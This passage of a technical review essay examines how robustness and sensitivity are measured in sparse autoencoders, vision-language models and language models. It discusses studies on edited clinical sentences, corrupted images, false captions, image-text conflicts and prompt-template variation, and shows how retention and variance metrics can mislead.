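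A harder test used real chest X-ray reports, with pairs such as "There is a small pleural effusion" and "There is no pleural effusion". Balogh tested GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 on four types of change: negation, left versus right, severity, and anatomical direction. The lower-tail response rose in all eight combinations of model and type of change, but by an average of only 0.0023 on GPT-2 and 0.0037 on Qwen 2.5. The starting values were also small, so the rises ranged from about a quarter to three quarters of the starting value. The largest absolute rise was for negation on Qwen 2.5, from 0.030 to 0.040.

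On the same Qwen reports, Balogh took the pairs to which the standard autoencoder had responded least and measured how the regularised one responded to them. Their mean relative response rose in every family, but their mean absolute displacement fell for negation and for left and right, with 95% intervals that exclude zero, and showed no clear change for the other two families. The relative response can rise while the code moves less only if some of the codes have become shorter. Absolute displacement is meant to catch this, so Balogh does not claim a general repair in absolute terms. On GPT-2, absolute displacement rose in all four families.

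The codes also became less faithful on edited sentences. On Qwen 2.5, the reconstruction error for the clinical pairs rose from about 0.006–0.008 to 0.040–0.044 of the signal, while the error on ordinary web text did not change. A test on ordinary text would not have shown this increase, just as accuracy on unedited graphs did not show what Dong and Qin's networks had lost.

### Is more response to a typo an improvement?

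Whether the responses should rise depends on the edit. Turning "positive" into "not positive" changes what a test result means, so the code should respond to it. Turning "hospital" into "hopsital" or "big" into "large" usually changes nothing that matters. The family of semantic substitutions contains both kinds of edit, such as "cat" to "dog" and "shop" to "store". The penalty treats all the families alike and encourages only evenness within each.

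On Gemma 2, the mean response to negations rose from 0.342 with the standard autoencoder to 0.614 with the regularised one, while the mean response to typos rose from 0.212 to 0.676. The table of percentages presents both increases as improvements, but the code now changes more for a typo than for a negation. On GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5, the response to negations rose by a larger proportion than the response to typos. This comparison resembles the relative sensitivity that Petrini and colleagues used for images, except that here one kind of edit changes the meaning and the other mostly doesn't.

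Other researchers treat a response to rewording as a defect. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define a feature's sensitivity as how reliably it activates on texts similar to those that normally activate it. A sensitive feature in their sense stays active when the wording changes, which is nearly the reverse of Balogh's usage. They found that many interpretable features had poor sensitivity, and that average sensitivity fell as autoencoders grew wider.

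In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced part of this problem to a common design that keeps only the $k$ features with the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. They paraphrased texts and counted how often a feature active on the original was still active on the paraphrase. For rare features on GPT-2, the rate was 64.5% at $k=32$ and 49.7% at $k=128$, while the width of the code made little difference. Many rare features score only just above the cutoff, so a slight rewording can push another feature past them. They then trained autoencoders to keep active features ranked above these competing features, and the rate for rare features rose by 8.8 percentage points.

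When a synonym replaces a word, their training and Balogh's would push the code in opposite directions, and neither is right for every feature. Huang and colleagues point out that some rare features may properly record word choice or grammar, which a paraphrase does change.

Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the presentation of 1,000 prompts while keeping the request the same. The codes of 27 existing autoencoders for eight language models shifted in consistent ways, and in all 27 the shifts were larger for added context and formatting than for small edits to punctuation or words. A shift in a code is therefore poor evidence that the code has responded to a change in meaning.

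Mei and Ma also trained simple safety classifiers on the codes of two models, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. Changes in presentation altered 4.2% to 9.5% of the classifiers' decisions. Restoring the original values of about 20 of the features that had moved most consistently removed about 72% of the resulting errors. A monitoring program that reads such codes would make the same errors, and training that amplifies every response could add to them.

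### Telling edits from harmless rewording

Balogh's most informative test for this purpose compares the edits with meaning-preserving controls. It uses the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms, which here equals the probability that the codes of a randomly chosen edited pair are further apart than those of a randomly chosen control pair. A value of 0.5 means that distance separates edits from controls no better than chance, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. If training increased all the distances by the same factor, the AUROC would not change.

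The table gives the difference between the regularised and the standard autoencoder, averaged over the edit families. Balogh estimated the uncertainty twice, first treating the families as fixed and then allowing that another researcher might have picked different ones.

| Model | Change in AUROC | 95% interval, same families | 95% interval, families resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | +0.037 | +0.013 to +0.063 | −0.014 to +0.087 |
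| Qwen 2.5 | +0.048 | +0.024 to +0.077 | +0.007 to +0.091 |
| GPT-2 | −0.010 | −0.049 to +0.024 | −0.078 to +0.064 |

On Qwen 2.5, the code would rank about five more comparisons correctly in every hundred, an improvement that holds under both intervals. The improvement on Gemma 2 holds for these families but may not extend to others. GPT-2 shows no sign of improvement, although its $V$ fell the most of the three. So a more even profile doesn't reliably improve the separation between edits and harmless rewording, and where it does, the benefit is small compared with the rises of 50% or more in some of the raw responses.

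### Can a classifier still read the distinction?

Distance in the code matters only insofar as it helps users read from the code whether a sentence is negated or how severe a condition is. Balogh tested whether this information could be read from the code by using *probes*, simple classifiers trained on the codes and then tested on new sentences.

The best result was for negation on Qwen 2.5, with sentence templates that the probe had not seen. A probe on the hidden state reached an AUROC of 1.00, so the language model represented the distinction fully. The standard code lost part of it, and a probe on that code reached 0.85. A probe on the regularised code reached 0.91, recovering about two fifths of the loss.

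Results on 78 Qwen negation pairs partly support Balogh's reasoning. On the 16 pairs with the weakest standard response, the probe favoured the right answer by a margin of 0.302, compared with 0.590 on the rest. Weak responses seem to go with weaker readability, although both numbers come from the same code. But the penalty's effect on those 16 pairs was uncertain. The margin rose by 0.055, with an interval from −0.087 to +0.257, and the number of correct answers rose from 15 to 16.

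Other probes got worse. When Balogh trained a Qwen autoencoder with the penalty on negations alone, the AUROC for negation fell from 1.00 to 0.81. This is the paired experiment in which $V$ dropped by about 99%, so by the measure that the training optimised, it was almost a complete success. On the X-ray reports, the weakest margins for telling left from right fell by 0.075 on Gemma 2, with an interval that excludes zero. Probes for dose and severity lost ground on all three models:

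| Change in AUROC | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose value | −0.099 | −0.039 | −0.156 |
| Severity | −0.156 | −0.061 | −0.017 |

The dose result is awkward because the change from 3 doses to 8 is the paper's opening example of a blind spot. Balogh replies that a digit appears explicitly in the text, so the standard code already gave a perfect reading and left nothing to repair. Balogh argues more generally that the penalty helps only where the standard code has room to improve. An experiment with artificial data fits this view, since the benefit to the probe fell to zero as the standard code approached a perfect score. Even at the chosen setting, the gain was only 0.016, with a standard error of about the same size.

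A ceiling explains why a probe fails to improve, but not why one drops from 1.00 to 0.81. The drop may occur because $D$ measures how far the code moves but not in which direction. Suppose 50 negations each move the code by the same distance, but in a different direction. The responses are large and $V$ is zero, yet a linear probe trained on some of the negations would have no common direction to detect in the others. The lower-tail response, absolute displacement and gain wouldn't reveal this either, because each is computed from distances alone.

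## Vision-language models whose answers survive damaged images

A *vision-language model* takes an image and text, such as a question about the image, and usually replies in text. It can answer some questions without using the image. For example, "yellow" is a good guess for the colour of a banana in a photograph. Blurring the photograph doesn't change that guess, and a robustness test counts the unchanged answer as a success.

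### How much accuracy survives without an image

One way to measure this is to destroy the image completely and count the answers that are still right. Liu, Leng and colleagues (2026) did this in *See First, Answer Later* with two versions of Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model from Alibaba. Both versions were trained to answer questions on the same examples, but one first went through an extra training stage meant to make it rely more on images. In that stage, it described the parts of an image that mattered for a question and was rewarded if a text-only model could answer the question from the description.

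The tests were ChartQA, which asks about charts, and GQA, which asks about photographs. Liu and colleagues blurred the images, added partial noise or replaced them with pure noise, and computed the *retention*

$$r = \frac{\text{accuracy on damaged images}}{\text{accuracy on clean images}}.$$

| Test and training | Clean accuracy | $r$, blur | $r$, partial noise | $r$, pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
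| ChartQA, standard | 51.88% | 0.084 | 0.753 | 0.062 |
| ChartQA, extra stage | 58.96% | 0.074 | 0.680 | 0.052 |
| GQA, standard | 52.13% | 0.838 | 0.874 | 0.525 |
| GQA, extra stage | 53.07% | 0.836 | 0.867 | 0.527 |

On GQA, the standard version kept more than half its accuracy when the image was pure noise, answering about 27% of all questions correctly. Guessing without the image can score even higher, since an earlier network that saw only the questions reached 42.1%. On charts, the standard version lost almost all its accuracy.

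The GQA result for blur therefore looks better than it is. The model keeps 84% of its total accuracy under blur, but 27 points of that accuracy don't depend on a usable image. Subtracting them leaves 24.8 points on undamaged images and 16.3 under blur, so the model keeps 66% of what it gained from the image. On ChartQA the same correction hardly matters, because the model scores very little on noise.

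Liu and colleagues conclude from the lower retention on ChartQA that the extra stage made the model rely more on the image. Multiplying the ratios out shows that both versions scored about 4.4% on blurred charts and about 3% on pure noise, and that with partial noise the version with the extra stage was slightly ahead, at 40.1% against 39.1%. Retention fell only because accuracy on clean charts rose by 7 points. This still supports the conclusion, since a model that had merely become better at guessing should have kept some of those 7 points under pure noise. On GQA, retention hardly changed, so there is no sign of greater reliance on the image.

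### The same ratio with the opposite meaning

Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) compute the same ratio for 13 models in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, but they call it relative robustness and treat a higher value as better. By that standard, the extra training stage made Qwen2-VL-2B less robust on charts.

An unchanged answer can reflect real invariance or lost sensitivity, depending on whether the damaged image still contains the answer. If a person can still read the height of a bar through the blur, the model's answer should stay the same. Pure noise removes the answer, so the correct reply is that the image doesn't show it. A model that still gives the original answer has inferred it from the question or guessed it, so high retention counts against the model. Partial noise can hide the relevant bar in one chart and leave it visible in another,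 so the difference between 0.680 and 0.753 is hard to interpret. An evaluator could settle this by asking people to answer from the damaged images, as Tramèr and colleagues did with their altered digits, and then scoring the legible and illegible images separately.

Sui and colleagues address part of the problem through their choice of questions. To build their test set, BENCH-C, they started with 4,000 multiple-choice questions, applied 19 kinds of corruption to the images at five strengths, and ran three small models on the results. They kept a question only if each of the three models changed its answer at some point as the damage grew. This removes questions that a model can answer steadily from the text alone. From the remaining questions, they selected 849 that produced varied answers or added variety to the set. Because they chose questions that corruption affects, the results don't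 estimate how often models fail in ordinary use.

The selection does not remove the effect of guessing. Emu3-Chat kept 88.4% of its accuracy under corruption, the fourth-best result, while Qwen2.5-VL kept 82.8%, the worst. But Emu3-Chat started at 35.2% and Qwen2.5-VL at 66.7%. If every question had four options, random guessing would score 25%. Counting only accuracy above that level, Emu3-Chat would have kept about 60% and Qwen2.5-VL about 72%, which reverses their order.

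### Probing inside the model

A model can also look robust because it makes poor use of information it has taken from the image. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *Response Wide Shut?* by measuring accuracy at several stages of processing. In the models they examined, a *visual encoder* turns the image into lists of numbers, a *projection* converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model, or *decoder*, writes the answer.

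The researchers trained probes to name the main object in a photograph from the output of each stage, and also scored the written answer. The photographs came from Pascal VOC, a collection of pictures of common objects. The corruptions were four kinds of noise, two kinds of blur, and snow. As a control, they trained probes for one of the models, LLaVA-NEXT, on shuffled labels. Those probes scored only 10% to 16%, which suggests the real probes were using information already present in the model.

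| Model | Encoder probe, clean → corrupted | Projection probe | Decoder probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 98.0 → 95.2% | 99.0 → 95.4% | 57.6 → 57.5% | 38.0 → 38.2% |
| InstructBLIP | 98.0 → 95.3% | 98.6 → 95.9% | 95.0 → 90.5% | 70.0 → 69.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 96.8 → 90.8% | 95.8 → 89.3% | 91.0 → 87.7% | 90.2 → 87.4% |
| LLaVA-NEXT | 97.3 → 89.7% | 96.6 → 88.2% | 94.1 → 87.3% | 94.1 → 87.3% |

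In all four models, the written answers lost less accuracy on corrupted images than the encoder probe did. Chandhok and colleagues argue that the answers only appear more robust, because visual information reaches the response poorly and so the effects of image damage do too. The clearest case is BLIP-2, whose written accuracy didn't fall at all but whose answers were already wrong on 62% of clean images. A probe could name the object from its encoder 98% of the time. Even on corrupted images, the encoder probe was more accurate than the written answers in every model.

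The explanation fits some of these models better than others. In InstructBLIP, the damage reached the decoder but hardly affected the written answers, which lost only 0.5 points, while the decoder probe lost 4.5 and the encoder probe 2.7. In LLaVA-NEXT, the written answers lost 7.2% of their accuracy and the encoder probe 7.8%, so there is little gap to explain.

Chandhok and colleagues gave the same Pascal VOC questions to Vicuna, a language model with no access to the images. Vicuna scored 8.7%, close to the 6.6% for random choice, while LLaVA-1.5 scored 90.2%, so LLaVA-1.5 was not guessing from the questions alone. A test with blank images would therefore have revealed no problem with LLaVA-1.5 on this task. But on photographs of dog breeds, a probe of its encoder scored 91.9% while its written answers scored 19.9%, so most of what the encoder had captured about the breed did not reach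 the answers.

The kind of edit also affects whether the written answers respond less than the encoder. Chandhok and colleagues tested LLaVA-NEXT again on a different set of photographs, changing either the background or the object. Blacking out the background improved the encoder probe by 10.8 points but the written answers by only 4.8, so the answers can also fail to reflect the full benefit of an improved image. Replacing the object with a silhouette and keeping the background lowered the encoder probe by 13.8 points and the written answers by 26.4, a weakness that a test with only noise and blur would have missed.

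### Answers that stay the same with less support

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions depends only on the option with the highest probability. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.9 on a clean image and 0.5 on a blurred one, with the other options sharing the rest. The answer hasn't changed, but the model now has much less support for it. Sui and colleagues measure this with the gap between confidence and correctness,

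$$C = |\,\text{correctness} - \text{probability of the chosen option}\,|,$$

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the example, $C$ rises from 0.1 to 0.5. They combine the change $\Delta C$ with the change $\Delta S$ in normalised entropy, which is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all options are equally likely:

$$\text{RAS} = -\Delta C - [\Delta C]_+[-\Delta S]_+ - [\Delta S]_+[-\Delta C]_+ .$$

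Here $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The second term adds a penalty when a model's probabilities become more concentrated as $C$ gets worse, for example when it becomes more confident in a wrong answer. The third term reduces the credit for an improvement that comes with greater uncertainty. A higher score is better.

| Answer on clean → corrupted image | Share of all pairs | Average $\Delta C$ | Average RAS |
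|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 39.9% | +0.019 | −0.019 |
| Right → wrong | 12.0% | +0.679 | −0.709 |
| Wrong → right | 4.8% | −0.516 | +0.462 |
| Wrong → wrong | 43.2% | −0.006 | −0.021 |

Correct answers that survive image damage lose some support, but the average loss of 0.019 is tiny compared with the loss when the answer becomes wrong. Losses on individual questions could still be large.

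Corruption also turned some wrong answers into right ones. Sui and colleagues report that mild corruption can raise a model's accuracy while making its option probabilities less reliable. This happens when corrections outnumber new errors but the answers that were already right lose support. Averaged over all corruptions and strengths, however, every model's accuracy fell, by between 4.0 and 11.5 points. On questions that a model had got wrong, the score improved as the damage grew worse, which would be surprising if the corruption were helping the model to see. Sui and colleagues interpret these gains as instability. If damage makes a model switch between options, it will sometimes switch to the right one by luck.

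RAS does not penalize a model for ignoring the image. A model that answered from the question alone would score zero, better than all 13 real models, whose averages ranged from −0.049 to −0.118. Reports of RAS or relative robustness therefore need to include clean accuracy and a question-only baseline.

### Making the caption false

Damaging an image removes information without creating a new correct answer. Leaving the image intact and making the text false tests more directly whether a model compares the two. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (Lee, 2025) applies this test to models that score the similarity between an image and a caption, $s(I,c)$, instead of answering questions.

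For 40,000 photographs with five human captions each, a program created paraphrases $c'$, for example by adding "a photo of". It also created false captions $c^\dagger$ by replacing one word for an object, a colour or a number, such as "cat" with "person". Lee then computed three quantities:

$$\text{invariance error} = \text{average } |s(I,c)-s(I,c')|,$$

$$\text{gap} = \text{average } \big(s(I,c)-s(I,c^\dagger)\big),$$

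and the *ordering rate*, the share of false captions that score lower than the original. A constant score would make all three 0, which is perfect only for the invariance error, and random scores would give an ordering rate of about 50%.

| Model | Invariance error | Gap | Ordering rate | Object | Colour | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 86.6% | 95.5% | 82.7% | 66.5% |
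| EVA02-CLIP L/14 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 89.6% | 95.6% | 86.9% | 76.5% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 90.8% | 96% | 89% | 76% |
| SigLIP base (224) | 0.055 | −0.017 | 47.4% | 46.6% | 47.7% | 49.3% |
| SigLIP large (384) | 0.013 | 0.002 | 53.8% | – | – | – |
| SigLIP2 base (224) | 0.041 | 0.008 | 64.9% | 69.5% | 60.8% | 60.7% |

The large SigLIP model's invariance error is close to that of the CLIP models, so it would pass a test that used only paraphrases. But it ranks true captions above false ones barely more often than chance, and a paraphrase changes its score by several times the average gap between true and false captions. The smaller SigLIP models do badly on both invariance and sensitivity.

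The models with good totals are also uneven across types of change. CLIP ViT-B/16 ranks the true caption first for 95.5% of object changes but only 66.5% of number changes. Its average gap for number changes is 0.004, half the size of its response to a harmless paraphrase. When Lee compared the original caption with one that was both paraphrased and false, the rate at which CLIP ViT-B/16 ranked the original first fell to 74.7%, while that of EVA02-CLIP stayed at about 90%.

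Lee attributes the difference between the families to training. CLIP learns to rank the right caption above the others in a batch, while SigLIP judges each image and caption pair separately. This may be part of the reason, but the SigLIP results need independent confirmation. An ordering rate below 50% when a caption names the wrong object is hard to reconcile with SigLIP's skill at naming objects in photographs. A fault in how the test prepared the text for SigLIP could also produce such a low rate.

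A simple program with 27 replacement words generates the false captions, and some of these captions may not be false. A grey-white wall could match either colour, and changing "one of the kites" to "three of the kites" need not contradict the picture. Such cases may account for some of the poor results on numbers.

### When the image and the text disagree

Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026), in *Which Source Wins?*, tested how much models rely on an image by giving them an image and a text that supported different answers. They made one of the two harder to read and measured whether the model shifted towards the other. A model that uses both sources sensibly should rely less on one it can no longer read.

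They built two kinds of conflict. In the first, the image showed the words of one school arithmetic problem and the text contained another, from the GSM8K collection. In the second, a chart and a written report gave different answers to the same question, in 229 cases that two of the researchers checked. They damaged the images with blur and noise, and the text by randomly deleting and replacing characters.

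Preference is the average log-probability per token of the text's answer minus that of the image's answer. The table shows the median shift in preference towards the undamaged source between no damage and the heaviest damage.

| Model | Arithmetic, image damaged | Arithmetic, text damaged | Chart damaged | Report damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.063 | 1.193 | 2.955 | 1.686 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.855 | 1.013 | 3.242 | 1.779 |
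| Idefics3-8B | 0.750 | 4.844 | 7.375 | 4.483 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.022 | 1.982 | 2.748 | 1.514 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.006 | 0.645 | 1.979 | 1.589 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.064 | 1.403 | 3.452 | 2.561 |

On the arithmetic problems, four of the six models barely shifted when the image became hard to read. The likelier explanation is that these models made little use of the image to begin with, although in an ordinary robustness test the result would look like strong resistance to blur and noise. Ghosh and colleagues note that several models favoured the text even when both sources were clean. On the charts, all six shifted substantially, and by more than they did when the report was damaged. LLaVA-OneVision's shift rose from 0.022 to 2.748, and the larger shift multiplies the ratio of the two answers' average token probabilities by about 16. A model can therefore make little use of images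 in one task and depend on them heavily in another.

Equal levels of damage may not be equally severe for images and text. Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for this by measuring how much accuracy the model lost to each kind of damage when it had only the damaged source. The difference between the two tasks remained after this adjustment. It also remained when a picture of a table replaced the chart, so the bars and axes are not needed to produce it. Two commercial models, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash, showed a difference in the same direction in their written answers about the charts.

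The cause is still unclear because the tasks differ in several ways. For instance, the report states its figure outright, while a chart takes more work to read. The probability measure also scores an immediate answer, with no working. In arithmetic tasks, its result matched the source the models followed in their written answers only 75.4% of the time.

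## Language models that answer the same way however a question is worded

The most common answer-preserving edit for a text-only language model is a change of wording. A *prompt template* is the fixed text around a question, such as "Choose the more plausible option" or "Help me pick the more likely cause". *Prompt sensitivity* is how much a model's results change between templates that ask for the same thing. According to *POSIX* (2024), which proposes an index of prompt sensitivity, users generally prefer less sensitive models even when benchmark scores are similar.

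### Average scores, single questions and the model that is always wrong

One measure of prompt sensitivity compares average scores. A tester runs the whole benchmark under each template and takes the standard deviation of the resulting accuracies. Another looks at one question at a time. If $s_{j,l}$ is the score on question $j$ under template $l$, and there are $k$ templates, the variance for that question is

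$$v_j = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{l=1}^{k}(s_{j,l}-\bar s_j)^2,$$

where $\bar s_j$ is the question's average score. When answers are simply right (1) or wrong (0) and the model is right under a share $p$ of the templates, this equals $p(1-p)$. It peaks at 0.25 when the model is right half the time.

Average scores across templates and variance on each question can give opposite results. Suppose a test has two questions, and a model gets one right only under template A and the other only under template B. The model scores 50% under both templates, so the average scores show no sensitivity to wording, but each question has the highest possible variance.

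A model that gets every question wrong under every template has zero variance by both measures, which counts as perfect robustness. Counting how often the model's answers agree across templates is stricter, but a model that repeats the same wrong answer still passes.

### Merging the lessons of several wordings

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis by Sadrieh (2026), addresses both training and measurement. A common way to reduce prompt sensitivity is to train on several wordings of each example. Training computes a gradient for each wording, which indicates how to adjust each of the model's parameters, and then averages these gradients. In a Llama model with about a billion parameters, Sadrieh found that for 57% of the parameters, the gradients from at least two wordings called for adjustments in opposite directions. Averaging cancelled about a fifth of the gradients' size.

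The thesis adapts a method for merging separately trained models to combine the gradients from different wordings. One version, PROMPT-TIES, first sets the smallest 20% of the values in each wording's gradient to zero. For each parameter, it then finds whether the positive or negative values have the larger total size, and averages only the values with that sign. If three wordings give a parameter values of +0.3, +0.2 and −0.1, ordinary averaging gives about +0.13 and PROMPT-TIES gives +0.25. A variant, PROMPT-DARE, drops a random 20% of the values instead of the smallest 20%.

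Sadrieh trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others, each with 5 to 15 templates. The main score, Rouge-L, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely a generated answer's wording matches the reference answer. On average, 54% of the gap between a question's best and worst template depended on the question, and no fixed ranking of the templates could explain it. The thesis therefore relies mainly on the variance within questions.

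Sadrieh also accounts for models that are always wrong by averaging the variance only over *solvable* questions. A question is solvable for a model if the model scores at least 0.375 on it under at least one template. The table compares PROMPT-TIES with plain gradient averaging on the same kind of training batch.

| Model | Average score, plain → PROMPT-TIES | Variance on solvable questions, plain → PROMPT-TIES |
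|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.504 → 0.500 | 0.119 → 0.067 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.547 → 0.541 | 0.111 → 0.056 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.640 → 0.643 | 0.034 → 0.026 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.561 → 0.550 | 0.034 → 0.034 |

The variance roughly halved in the two small models. The large ones gained little or nothing, perhaps because Sadrieh trained only a small set of added weights in them. Shuffling all the wordings together gave the highest average score on three of the four models but did not reliably lower the variance.

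The comparison includes PPCL, an earlier method that adds the usual kind of invariance penalty, which penalizes differences in a model's output probabilities between wordings. It gave the lowest variance of any method on Llama 3.1 8B and the highest on Qwen3 0.6B. On both Llama models, PPCL made the outputs agree most closely on the kinds of task used in training, but it lost that advantage on new tasks.

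### What the restriction to solvable questions leaves out

The restriction stops a model from earning credit for questions it never gets right. How well this works depends on the definition of "solvable". The next table shows how much PROMPT-TIES reduces variance, relative to plain averaging, under different rules. In the last row, the program ignores the generated text and checks which of the listed answers the model assigns the highest probability.

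| Questions counted | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3 0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 44% |
| Score of at least 0.375 under some template | 44% | 50% |
| Perfect score under some template | 25% | 35% |
| Correct listed answer most likely under some template | 11% | 2% |

The gain remains after questions with very low scores are removed, so those questions do not explain it. But it shrinks when a question needs a perfect score to count as solved. Rouge-L gives partial credit to a wrong answer that shares words with the right one, so a model that gives such an answer every time can pass the 0.375 threshold with no variance. The stricter rule removes these questions, and it raised the small Llama model's variance much more after PROMPT-TIES (from 0.067 to 0.095) than after plain averaging (from 0.119 to 0.127). This suggests that PROMPT-TIES had left more questions that the model answered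 consistently but imperfectly.

The last row can be read in two ways. Sadrieh argues that this scoring hides sensitivity, because the correct option can stay slightly ahead while the model's written text changes a lot. Alternatively, PROMPT-TIES may have mostly made the form of the answers more consistent, with less effect on which option the model favoured.

A question can also leave the solvable set because training made the model worse at answering it. Sadrieh shows this with six questions from COPA, a test of cause and effect, choosing those on which the small Llama model trained on shuffled wordings was least consistent. One asks whether a couple who got engaged then planned a wedding or took some time apart. The model trained on shuffled wordings answered correctly under three of the seven templates, and the one trained with PROMPT-TIES under none.

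With each answer scored as right or wrong, the six questions had an average variance of 0.245 before PROMPT-TIES. After it, the model no longer gave its three correct answers about the engaged couple, which left five solvable questions with an average variance of 0.090. If it had kept those answers, the average would have been 0.116, so losing them improved the score. The total number of correct answers still rose from 20 to 29 out of 42, but almost any other model would look steadier on questions chosen this way.

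The same can happen on a larger scale. When answers are scored as right or wrong, and the variance within questions falls while average accuracy stays the same, the model has become right more often on some questions and less often on others. This holds only roughly for the results above, because Rouge-L has intermediate scores, but a halved variance with an unchanged average doesn't show that the model understands more of the questions. Testers could guard against this mistake by comparing all models on the same questions and reporting how many each model solves.

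Even with a perfect definition of "solvable", measuring variance only on solvable questions would not detect a constant model. On yes-or-no questions, a model that always answers "yes" is right under every template when the correct answer is "yes" and wrong under every template otherwise. The restriction removes the questions it gets wrong, and the variance on the rest is zero. Accuracy would reveal this problem but could miss a milder one. A model might use the premise and the options properly but be too insensitive to the instruction, which is the part that changes between templates.

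None of the thesis's tests includes an edit that changes the correct answer, so they can't detect whether a model has learned to disregard the wording of instructions. COPA would allow a matched control, in which the instruction to choose the "most plausible" of two options is changed to "least plausible". This reverses the correct answer with an edit no larger than an ordinary rewording. A model that disregarded the wording would give the same answer to both versions.

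### Steadier because more capable?

A model can also become more stable without being trained for stability, and whether that is good depends on the cause. The most favourable explanation is that the model has become better at the task. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with public weights on 100 questions from each of six datasets. They asked each question in 24 configurations, which combined paraphrases, different numbers of worked examples, random characters and different temperatures (which control how random the output is). A question counted as consistent only if all 24 answers were the same.

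Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency across combinations of model and dataset. This is evidence against the worst case, a model that gives the same answer to every question. Such a model would be perfectly consistent but inaccurate, which would place it far above the trend, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report few outliers. They also separate questions that a model always got right from those it always got wrong, and find much the same pattern for the first group alone.

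Accuracy and consistency are related partly by arithmetic, since a model that is nearly always right must usually give the same answer. To show that arithmetic doesn't explain all of the consistency, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues calculate how often a model would be right in all 24 configurations if each answer were independent of the others. At 96% accuracy this is $0.96^{24}$, or about 38%. On IMDB, where the models classified film reviews as positive or negative, the calculation gave 33% to 54%, while the actual consistency was 81% to 94%.

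That baseline is easy to exceed because it treats all questions as equally hard. A model that always solved the same 96% of questions and always failed the other 4% would far exceed it. So would a model that ignored some feature of the input and therefore consistently failed questions where that feature mattered.

Competence also doesn't explain every difference in consistency. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, two open models from OpenAI differed by one point in accuracy, but the larger was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that researchers may need to put less effort into measuring robustness separately, because it will improve as performance does. But none of their configurations changes the correct answer, so the results do not show that sensitivity to edits that do change it will also improve.

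### Steadier because the scoring improved?

Some of the measured instability comes from how answers are scored, not from the models. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. Where they could, they scored the answers twice, first with the usual automatic rules and then with another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which judged whether the answer matched the reference. For multiple-choice questions, the usual rule compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options. Other rules search the text for an answer in a fixed format.

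On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Google's Gemma 2's accuracy across templates was 0.28 under the usual rule and 0.005 with the judge. The average correlation between rankings of four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 with the usual rule to 0.92 with the judge. On a mathematics benchmark whose scoring program already recognises equivalent expressions, variation was low with both methods.

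Hua and colleagues found the same effect in older models. For Llama 2 7B, the deviation fell from 0.141 to 0.018 when the judge replaced rigid scoring rules. Comparing an old model scored by rigid rules with a new one scored by a judge could therefore show a large gain in robustness even if the models hardly differ.

Rigid scoring accounts for most of the swings in the averages, but the model is still sensitive to the template on individual questions. Three students checked Gemma 2's answers to 50 questions from each multiple-choice benchmark, under all 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, the answers were either all right or all wrong for 86% of the questions, and the other 14% changed with the template even though the model's overall accuracy barely moved. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, only 52% were consistent in this way, including the questions that the model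 always got wrong.

Rigid scoring does not always exaggerate the effect of wording. When Sadrieh compared the likelihoods of listed answers instead of scoring the generated text, the gap between the best and worst templates shrank in all four models.

### Steadier because one rule decides every case?

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) suggests that newer models are more consistent in choices about risk because they increasingly calculate expected value, the average payoff weighted by probability. This calculation gives the same result however the problem is phrased.

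The test offers a choice between a gamble that pays 20 tokens with a probability of 50% and nothing otherwise, and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. The sure amount at which a model is indifferent between the two is its *certainty equivalent*. Lower values mean more caution. A model that maximises expected value switches from the gamble to the sure amount at about 10 tokens, but its estimated certainty equivalent is about 9.5 because the offers are in whole tokens. For OpenAI's full-size models, the estimate rose from 7.57 with GPT-4.1 to 9.29 with GPT-5.1 and 9.49 with GPT-5.6. Over the same generations, the answers depended less on details such as the order of the options.

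Among four recent models, swapping the order of the options moved the certainty equivalent of Claude Opus 5 by 0.95 tokens and that of the other three by nothing. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but the numbers are spreads, so they mean the opposite.)

Results from older models give some support to this explanation. Their choices came closer to expected value when they saw all the sure amounts together or wrote out their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier. But other scenarios show that models can answer consistently without using expected value. When the scenario said that a low outcome would have a drastic consequence, such as closing a bridge, models chose cautiously and rewording hardly changed their choices. When the low outcome was just a smaller quantity, rewording shifted the cautious choices much more. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively conclude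 that answers are stable when the scenario lets a model settle on a single rule, whatever that rule is.

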